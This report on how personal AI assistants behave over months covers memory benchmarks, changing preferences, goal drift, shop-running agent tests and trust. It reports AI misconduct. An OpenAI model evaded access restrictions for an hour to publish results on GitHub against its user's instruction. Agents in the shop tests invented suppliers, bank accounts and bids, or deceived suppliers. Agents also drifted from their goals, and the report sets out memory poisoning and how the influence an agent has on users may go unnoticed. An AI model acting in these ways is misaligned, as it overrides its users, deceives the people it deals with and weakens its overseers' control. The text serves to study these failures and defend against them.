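An agent also has to decide how much to trust what people say about themselves. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and recommends tracking a user's behaviour instead of relying on what they reported at the start. One study it cites found that preferences people stated at the beginning of a session often differed from their later behaviour and drifted over time. But behaviour isn't always the better guide. Someone who has resolved to stop ordering takeaways, and then orders one, may still want the agent to take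 the resolution seriously.

### How well memory systems handle updates

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark that tests whether language-model systems can keep track of facts that change. A program simulated the lives of ten people over a week, a month and a quarter, and recorded every change in their preferences, activities and goals. Language models then turned each simulated session into a conversation. Over a quarter, each person had about 2,000 conversations and 1,170 changes to the record. Of these changes, 63% were additions, 18% were updates and 19% were deletions.

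The questions cover three tasks. A system has to recall facts, combine them (for example, to work out what is left of a grocery budget), or recommend something that suits the person's current tastes. Many earlier tests gave full marks to an answer that contained the right facts, even if it mixed in old ones. Memora subtracts a penalty:

score = share of current facts included − λ × share of outdated facts wrongly used

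Here λ is the share of a question's marking criteria that concern outdated facts, and a score can't fall below zero. An answer that meets all three criteria for current facts but fails the only criterion for outdated facts scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75.

The six memory systems that Uddin and colleagues tested scored 40 to 72 out of 100 on recall over a week, but only 15 to 41 over a quarter. No system scored above 11 over a quarter on questions that required combining facts. The average penalty for outdated facts, summed over the three tasks, grew from about 18 points over a week to 29 over a quarter. The penalty shrank for language models that received the conversations directly, without a memory system, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted into what the models could read at once, so old and new facts dropped out together.

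The researchers also examined 25 wrong recommendations from the system that did best on that task. Outdated memories caused 16 of them. For example, one simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still recommended a historical biography.

Memora is a harsh test because two thousand conversations in a quarter is about 22 a day, far more than most people would have with an assistant. All six memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores may understate what a newer model could do with the same notes. The rising penalty is more informative than the scores because it suggests that a system that keeps adding notes without retiring old ones will use more outdated facts as its memory grows.

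### Remembering without acting

An assistant can update its memory correctly and still behave as if nothing had changed. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, July 2026) measures this gap with two tests of the same preference. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "Know" test is a direct question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test is a request that doesn't mention the allergy, such as planning a spring picnic. A language model judged whether the assistant's answer took the allergy into account better than the same assistant's answer without any memory.

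The experiment covered 16 systems and 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people. Each preference appeared in three versions. The user either stated it outright, mentioned it in passing in an email they wanted polished, or implied it, for instance by asking for non-drowsy tablets for sneezing. Averaged over these versions, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

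Details mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but only 56% of those mentioned during another task. This matters for an assistant that handles email, because people often reveal a change in their lives while asking for something else.

Health and medical preferences had the lowest rate of use, followed by preferences about therapy and emotional life. The systems recalled therapy preferences better than any other kind, so poor recall can't explain their low use. Feng and colleagues suggest that choosing a picnic site to suit an allergy takes more reasoning than choosing a restaurant to suit a favourite cuisine.

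To find out where the process broke down, researchers examined 722 cases in which the memory system Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Supplying the relevant piece of the original conversation fixed 31% of the failures. Replacing the conversation with a plain statement of the preference fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model didn't follow the preference even when given the plain statement.

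A clear sentence at the right moment could therefore have prevented more than four-fifths of these failures. An assistant could store "has coeliac disease, diagnosed in April" as well as the conversation in which the user mentioned it, and retrieve that sentence before buying food. It would still have to judge which sentences are relevant, and models also apply irrelevant memories to tasks.

The two-thirds figure comes from invented users. It may be too low, because if a model happened to suggest a pollen-free picnic without any memory, an equally good answer with memory might not count as an improvement. But each preference appeared in only one passage and never changed, which made the task easier than it would be in ordinary life.

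Results are better for learning preferences that stay the same. In MultiSessionCollab, a benchmark from January 2026, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users three preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as short answers with the main points at the end. Each user solved 20 problems from each of five problem sets, one problem per session. When the agent went against a preference, the user corrected the agent instead of making progress on the problem. After each session, the agent wrote down what it had learned and updated its memory.

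With this memory, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B solved 46.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% without it. Corrections fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session, and most of the gain came within the first five sessions. The benefit depended on good notes. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

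Nineteen people then tried agents with and without memory in three consecutive sessions, in a study that took each person about 90 minutes. By the third session, the median conversation in the coding group took six turns with memory and ten without. In the group that mixed writing, mathematics and coding, it took four turns with memory and eight without. But participants said the preferences the agent had learned worked less well than those they restated during the session, and that personalisation was weaker when the type of task changed.

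The participants adopted their preferences for the study and kept them throughout, and the simulated users' preferences didn't change either. Mehri and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Their results are good evidence that an agent can stop asking for the same instruction every day, but they don't show that it would notice when the user no longer wants short answers.

### A stable account that can still change

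An assistant is hard to work with if it revises its view of the user after every surprise, or if it never revises it. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a perspective paper on agents that support patients for months or years, calls keeping a consistent view "coherence" and revising it "adaptation". An agent with too much coherence treats a tentative guess as a settled belief, while one that adapts too much fragments the patient's history and starts each conversation from scratch.

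One example is endometriosis, a chronic condition that causes pelvic pain and fatigue. A patient may spend years trying to connect symptoms with their triggers. An agent could help by remembering why each treatment was tried or stopped, along with hypotheses such as "pain gets worse two days before a period if sleep has been poor." If a treatment stops working, the agent should question its own model before concluding that the patient has stopped following the plan. If the patient's main goal shifts from reducing pain to becoming pregnant, much of the earlier advice may no longer apply, but the symptom history still does.

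Lin and colleagues propose labelling each belief as tentative or confirmed, recording its source, and keeping goals with their dates. They haven't built or tested such an agent. Their proposal fits the failures in Memora, where the system stored old and new preferences together and retrieved the wrong one. For the six-month assistant, an entry might read: "No meetings before ten. Tentative. Based on three refusals, 3 to 14 March. Check again in mid-April." If the user confirms it, the assistant can change the label to confirmed and drop the check. If the user deletes something that an entry depends on, the assistant has to reconsider the entry and tell the user if its advice is now less certain.

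People also benefit from stability. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their review that people can adapt to an agent's errors if they are systematic, but not if they are random. They recommend prioritising consistent behaviour over accuracy, but warn that people may like a very rigid agent less. The assistant should probably revise its internal estimates often but change its visible habits rarely, and announce when it does change a habit, for example by saying, "You've turned down three early meetings, so I'll suggest times after ten from now on."

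### When abilities change

Wrongly guessing whether someone can still manage their own medicines is more serious than misjudging their taste in restaurants. The largest research effort on this question in these sources is AI-CARING, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation that links eight universities and has Amazon and Google as sponsors. It aims to help older adults live at home for longer, and it works with people who have mild cognitive impairment, their relatives and their professional carers. People with this condition have more trouble with memory or thinking than is usual for their age, but can still do most everyday things themselves.

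AI-CARING's *Research Projects* reports that about 20% of people over 65 have such a diagnosis and that 33% of patients develop dementia within five years. By that figure, two-thirds don't develop it in that time, so an assistant shouldn't treat the diagnosis as the start of a steady decline.

The institute has three lines of foundational research. The first is on modelling how a person behaves over a long period, which could help a system detect changes and adapt to them. The second is on coordination among several agents and people, and the third is on systems that respect social norms and earn trust. A further programme develops ways to measure whether such assistants work. These are aims, presented without test results. They show what researchers in the field think such an assistant needs, but they are not evidence that any system can reliably recognise a change in someone's abilities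 at home.

Whether a person's ability is improving or declining matters as much as its current level. Suppose the six-month assistant's user makes mistakes in three out of ten bill payments in June. If they made mistakes in one out of ten in January, they may be declining, and more help could prevent a missed insurance payment. If it was six out of ten in January, shortly after a stroke, they are getting better. Taking over the bills would remove practice that may be helping them recover, and would imply that the assistant considers them incapable.

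Ten payments are also too few to be sure that the user's error rate has risen. Someone who steadily averages one mistake in ten payments will make three or more in about 7% of batches of ten. The mistakes may also have a cause other than the user's mind, such as a redesigned bank website or a new medicine that makes the user drowsy.

Lin and colleagues describe how an agent might reduce its help as a patient recovers. When a patient with heart failure first goes home from hospital, the agent checks in often and gives instructions, because a missed dose or rapid weight gain can be dangerous. As the patient stabilises, the agent makes fewer routine checks but still flags important changes. It also starts to review trends with the patient instead of telling them what to do. Lin and colleagues warn that always directing a person may erode their independence, but always deferring to them may overburden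 them when they are exhausted or unwell.

For the bills, the assistant could begin with a reminder, then fill in the form for the user to check, and pay on its own only if those steps fail. This limits the harm if it has misjudged whether the user is improving or declining. It should also leave the user some of the task where mistakes do little harm. Once the assistant pays every bill, it can no longer tell whether the user could do it, so it will miss a recovery. And if it fixes every mistake without comment, neither the user nor their doctor may notice a decline until it is severe, much as an autopilot can hide ice on a wing from the crew.

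Asking the user is less reliable here than for early meetings. A person with memory problems may not know how many bills they've paid twice, and someone who fears losing their independence has a reason to say that everything is fine. A relative may notice more but may also value caution over the user's independence. The assistant can at least show the user the facts ("the gas bill went out twice in May") and ask what kind of help they would like. It shouldn't present its guess as a diagnosis.

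### When the agent causes the change

Over six months, an assistant may itself influence what its user wants, through what it suggests, praises or leaves out. If it does, "do what the user wants" is no longer enough to determine what the assistant should do.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly content with her diet, but she would have been horrified by that outcome when she first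 asked for help.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, which normally has one fixed reward function. In their version, an action can change the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

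In their example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the assistant adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, two exposures total zero and three total +100, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing over three or more steps. An assistant that follows Bob's original wishes would leave him alone.

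That seems to favour serving the original self, but this rule fails if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts. The agent would then preserve his beliefs and pull him back if he began to doubt them. The rule also fails for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

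Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which self an agent should serve:

| Whose wishes count | Where the answer fails |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after a few steps |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final self approves of it |
| The person's at the start | It can lock Bob into a belief he might have outgrown, or make Derek a miserable poet |
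| Those the person would have had without the agent | It can still push Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people improve on the course they would have taken |
| The person's at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they change | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | It favours clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
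| Those of one self chosen as the right one | Someone has to make that choice, and the agent may still change the person into someone else |
| Those of every self the person could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the agent | The selves often disagree, which again leaves only doing nothing |

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit comes too late to count. But a one-step planner always chooses clickbait, while a planner that looks further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. They prove that if the person's average score would be higher after the switch than it could be without it, an agent that adds up scores moment by moment will cause the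 switch, as long as it plans far enough ahead. An assistant built to please its user over many months would have a long planning horizon.

They see signs of the same problem in existing systems. People who help to train language models usually rate a reply after reading it, so training on their ratings resembles serving the final self. A model can then earn a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

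Other proposals have similar problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. But someone has to choose the weights, and the agent can influence the future selves whose values are weighed. The same paper suggests that rapidly updating an agent's model of the user could partly prevent the agent from locking in old values. Carroll and colleagues point out that updates may not be enough, because if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, asking him again what he wants will show that he wants more conspiracy theories.

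User ratings may not reveal an agent's influence on people's decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that tailored its advice to people's circumstances changed their decisions, but the researchers detected no change in how people rated the agent. Participants did report feeling more influenced, so it seems worth asking about influence directly instead of relying on ratings.

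The examples of Bob and Derek are tiny models with chosen numbers. They prove that each answer can fail, but they don't show how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows every reward function the person might have and what would happen if it did nothing. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. The mathematics alone also can't determine which influence is bad. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercises that a patient dreads at first and later values, many people would want the agent to go ahead, even with the same numbers.

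Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their model leaves out people's explicit wishes about how they want to be influenced, which an assistant can ask about before a conflict arises. When Alice tells it to refuse fast food, it could reply, "If you change your mind later, should I refuse, remind you of this, or just order?" She would then have chosen how much her January instruction binds her later, before the assistant had months to influence that choice. She may still regret her answer by spring, and it doesn't settle whether the earlier or later Alice is right.

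## What makes an agent less reliable the longer it runs?

An assistant can become less reliable even if its user's needs don't change. Over six months it may lose an instruction, drift from a goal, store something false or get a new language model. These problems need different remedies. For example, a bigger memory won't help an assistant that has stored a lie from a stranger.

### Instructions that disappear

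A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each time the assistant acts, its software sends the model the user's instructions, recent messages, results from tools and some stored notes. The model can read only a limited amount at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the history outgrows the window, the software has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction.

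An assistant can easily lose a user's restrictions when its history is summarized, because a summary mostly records what happened, and a restriction that the assistant has obeyed leaves no event to record. Suppose the user writes in January, "Draft replies to my landlord, but don't send any until my solicitor has read them." Three weeks later, the software summarizes the history as "User is in a dispute with the landlord about a deposit. Six replies drafted so far." The summary is accurate, but it omits the restriction, so the assistant now has no reason to hold back the seventh reply.

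The risk grows each time the software summarizes an earlier summary. Suppose it compacts the history once a week, and each summary independently has a 95% chance of keeping the restriction. The chance that the restriction survives 26 weeks is then 0.95^26, or about 26%. At 99% per summary, it is 77%. The 95% and 99% figures are invented, and the chance of survival would probably be higher for a rule that comes up every day and lower for one about a rare event.

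OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI published no figures.

A simple precaution is to keep standing restrictions in a separate list. The software adds this list word for word to every call and never summarises it. Where a mistake would be serious, the restriction can be built into the tool. For example, the email program can block any message to the landlord that the user hasn't approved, even if the summary left the restriction out.

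### Goals that drift

An instruction can also gradually lose its effect even though it stays in the context word for word. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this "goal drift" by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agent towards profit, but contained no instructions to change its goal.

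The main drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure than in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The experiment used four models from 2024, with 20 runs per setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

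In another version of the experiment, closer to what happens to a personal assistant, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agents were at returning to their original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and only by leaving old investments unsold.

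All four models failed to undo earlier actions more often than they took new wrong ones. The six-month assistant could make the same mistake after Christmas. In December its user says, "Get the presents here on time, whatever it costs." In January the assistant goes back to cheap delivery, but it never cancels the premium delivery subscription it took out for the presents.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, which kept the context just as long but removed the behaviour from it. Most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. We would expect this if the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically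 significant.

Some of these results don't hold for newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with seven models from 2025, using a more explicit prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. In a further test, the older GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted off course before a newer model took over for ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and in the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old investments in place.

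Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new one, and the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers mostly did too. A user who edits a standing instruction therefore can't assume the edit has taken effect, because the context may still hold weeks of examples of the old behaviour. Starting a fresh session after an important change would remove those examples.

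The effect depended on the setting. In these simulations, agents chose between two goals, and each step had a fairly clear right answer. When agents instead had to decide the order of hospital patients in a queue, all the newer models except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted under pressure.

### Errors that build on each other

An agent can keep to its goal and still fail because it acts on a false belief. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and have the machine restocked. None of these tasks is hard, but a run could last 2,000 messages and more than 200 simulated days. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same work for five hours.

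| Operator | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best model beat the person on average, but in its worst run it didn't sell a single item. Failures usually began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and got an error message. A person would have waited until the afternoon, but the agents acted as if the error were a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

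The evidence suggests that a full context is not the whole explanation for the decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped an average of 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could read 60,000 tokens of its history than when it could read 10,000 or 30,000. Note-taking didn't help much either. The agents had unlimited space for notes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread it.

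Failure to recover from errors may matter more than any gradual decline in an agent's ability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course on any day and never recovers. After 100 days, 37% of such agents will still be on course, even though the daily risk has stayed the same. If someone notices and corrects the problem within three days on average, the agent works about 97% of the time. A user who checks on the six-month assistant twice a week could therefore prevent much of what looks like decay.

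In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried the same business with a small, real shop in its San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts and free items. After one of them questioned giving Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they were nearly all of the customers, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 31 March it described a conversation with a supplier's employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or why it ended.

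Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business rarely had a losing week after these changes. Because so much changed at once, it's unclear which change mattered most, but Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective.

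A second agent, appointed as Claudius's manager, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. For the same reason, a second copy of the six-month assistant would be a poor check on the first.

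The breakdowns of early 2025 are no longer a good guide to what the best models can do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the test that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the summer of 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs, the company behind the tests, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. The comparison is rough because the record comes from a run described as competitive, and the human estimate may be for a machine without rivals.

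Opus 5 also invented supplier bids while setting its record. *AutoVend* (2026), one of several new tests of agents that run shops, notes that a final balance does little to explain why an agent did well or badly. A real shop owner would want to know whether the profit came from good purchasing or from lying to suppliers.

### Long runs and persistence

A more capable agent is less likely to collapse over a long run, but it has more time to do something it shouldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

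In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task was a public benchmark whose instructions said to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the user's. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this step.

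After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. Suppose the six-month assistant is trying to get a £30 refund. It emails the shop, then the manager, then the manager again at home, then the manager's business partner. Each message is polite and might pass a check by itself, but together they amount to harassment.

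OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. It also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to see what a session had done. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access, and by the time of the report had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

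This is useful evidence that monitoring whole sequences can help, but OpenAI was assessing its own system and gave no rates. The replays also tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had led OpenAI to build them. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out.

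### Memories that were never true

A note in an agent's memory can be irrelevant, out of date, or false from the start. The model may make up the false information itself. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had invented. People can also supply false information. During a vote on what to call the manager agent, a member of staff told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Deliberately planting a false memory to influence what an agent does later is called memory poisoning.

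Suppose in March the assistant reads an email that seems to come from the user's plumber and gives new bank details. It saves the note "Plumber's account ends in 4417" and files the email. In June the plumber fixes a tap, and the user says, "Pay the plumber." The user might have noticed the sender's odd address in March, but by June neither the user nor the assistant is looking at the email, and the note looks like any other saved fact.

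A single payment based on a wrong note makes the error harder to find, because the payment history then matches the note. Xu and colleagues describe personalised agents as a loop in which stored information shapes the agent's actions and the results refine the stored information. This loop lets an agent improve with use, but it can also produce records that seem to support a false entry.

Notes that have lost their origin can cause problems even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes "context collapse", in which memories from different occasions look equally relevant because the details of those occasions are gone. Its system stores each memory with the event's time, place, people and topic, and the session in which it came up. When a question implies particular conditions, such as a date, the system prioritizes memories that match them.

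With this, GPT-4o averaged 46.5 out of 100 on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 39.1 for the best rival system. Both averages weight four kinds of question equally. Yang and colleagues report an average of 51.7 for their own system, but only equal weighting reproduces the figure they give for the rival. The gain was about four points for each of three other models. These tests measured accuracy and included no attacks, so they don't show whether the system would resist a planted note, which can carry a correct date.

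To defend against planted notes, the assistant also needs to track who each entry came from and limit how it uses the entry accordingly. The software should record the source, because a language model that writes its own source labels can make mistakes or be tricked into writing a false label. The labels could distinguish what the user said, what the assistant inferred and what an outsider wrote. The assistant might use an outsider's entry to suggest a restaurant, but never to change a payee, a permission or a standing restriction. A summary that combines several entries should keep the least trusted label among them, so that an outsider's claim doesn't become a trusted fact when the software condenses its notes.

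Designers can also separate data from instructions. The assistant may take the amount due from an invoice but should not follow any instructions in it. This is hard to guarantee inside a language model, which receives the user's request and the invoice as one stream of text. The surrounding software can enforce the separation more easily, for example by blocking payment to a new account until the user confirms it, whatever the model concludes.

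The user should be able to read and delete what the assistant has stored. But after six months there may be thousands of entries, and hardly anyone will read through them. A short message when the assistant is about to act on an entry is likely to work better. Before paying a plumber, for example, it could write, "I'm about to pay £140 to the account ending in 4417. The account number comes from an email of 3 March, and you haven't confirmed it." The user can then phone the plumber to check the number.

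### When the provider replaces the model

The largest change in an agent often happens overnight, when the provider replaces its language model. A newer model is usually better on average but may not be better at everything. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, which had used deception to win, but earned less. A user who relied on the agent to haggle might notice only that it now gets worse deals.

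Even an update that makes fewer mistakes can leave the user worse off, because the mistakes may be in new places. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of this:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old model handles 80 of 100 typical requests correctly. Over several months, the user has learned which 20 it gets wrong and checks only those. Two possible updates would each get 90 right.

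| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 requests the old model got right | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Right on the other 20 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Total right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Compatibility with the old model | | 100% | 90% |
| Mistakes the user misses by checking as before | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both updates halve the number of mistakes, leaving ten. With update A, all ten are in requests the user already checks. With update B, eight are in requests the user has stopped checking, so more mistakes go unchecked than before the update. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

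Bansal and colleagues suggested training a new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. This can reduce overall accuracy, so the provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Their measure works better for tasks that are either done correctly or not, such as making a payment, than for tasks like choosing a birthday present, where several choices may be fine and a language model may pick a different one each time.

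The assistant has a record of what its user has learned to leave unchecked, but the provider can't know this for each user. Before an update takes effect, the software could run the last month's requests through the new model, without sending or buying anything, and compare the results with the ones the user accepted. If 12 out of 300 differ in an important way, the user can review those 12 and get some idea of what to watch. A month's requests won't include rarer tasks, such as the yearly tax return, so these need extra checking the first time they come up after the update.

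If the new model receives the full history of its predecessor's work, it may also copy the predecessor's bad habits, as several of the newer models did when they took over the investment fund. Without any history, it will lack the information to interpret a Friday request for "the usual". A reasonable handover would include the user's instructions and restrictions word for word, facts whose source is known, and a list of unfinished tasks, such as cancelling the delivery subscription.

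## How do trust and checking change with experience?

People decide what to check largely from experience. They check an assistant's work less after a run of good bookings and more after a missed flight. This is sensible, but it can leave them checking the wrong things if an update changes which tasks the assistant gets wrong. Such an update does the most harm in tasks the user has stopped checking.

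### Appropriate reliance

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which means that people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. They defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when something is at stake. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a booking without reading it. Reliance does not always match trust, because a user who distrusts the assistant may still accept everything it does when they are too busy to check.

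How much a user should check depends on the stakes as well as the agent's reliability. Suppose a grocery order takes a minute to check, and a bad order takes 15 minutes to sort out. If 2% of orders are bad, checking saves 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. A flight booking takes two minutes to check, but a wrong date might be as bad as losing ten hours. Even if only 1% of bookings are wrong, checking saves the equivalent of six minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile for the flights but not the groceries, even though the agent is more reliable with flights. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a check always finds the mistake.

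Mirsky and colleagues want designers to measure whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, because approval rates alone are a poor measure of this. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, three of which are bad. One refuses the three bad requests, and the other refuses three good ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second user approves all three bad ones.

### How trust builds and breaks

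Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how trust changes as a person watches an agent succeed and fail:

trust = weighted successes / (weighted successes + weighted failures)

Both counts start above zero to represent the person's attitude before the first task. Each success adds a fixed amount to the first count, and each failure adds a fixed amount to the second. The amounts differ between people, but for most people a failure adds more than a success.

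Suppose the six-month assistant's user starts with counts of 4 and 2, a success weighs 1 and a failure weighs 5.

| What happens | Weighted successes | Weighted failures | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 20 successes | 24 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 failure | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |
| 60 more successes | 84 | 7 | 0.92 |

It takes 60 successes to make up for one failure. An early failure also lowers trust more than a late one. If the assistant's first action fails, trust falls from 0.67 to 0.36, but after 200 successes a failure only lowers it from 0.99 to 0.97. If the assistant's reliability stays the same, trust eventually settles at a fixed value, which for this user is 0.79 when the assistant succeeds 95% of the time.

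The growing inertia is a problem if the agent changes. Suppose that after 200 successes an update cuts the assistant's success rate to 80%. Over the next 50 actions the assistant fails ten times, and the user's trust falls to 0.82. A new user with the same starting attitude who saw only those 50 actions would have a trust of 0.46. The long record keeps the first user's trust high even though most of it predates the update.

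Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each did 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after every trial. For each person, the model used the first ten ratings, then one rating in every ten, plus what it had learned from the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang had to remove some information that the older models normally use.

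The model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four participants almost always reported very little trust, whatever the drones did. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it doesn't show whether trust follows the same curve over six months.

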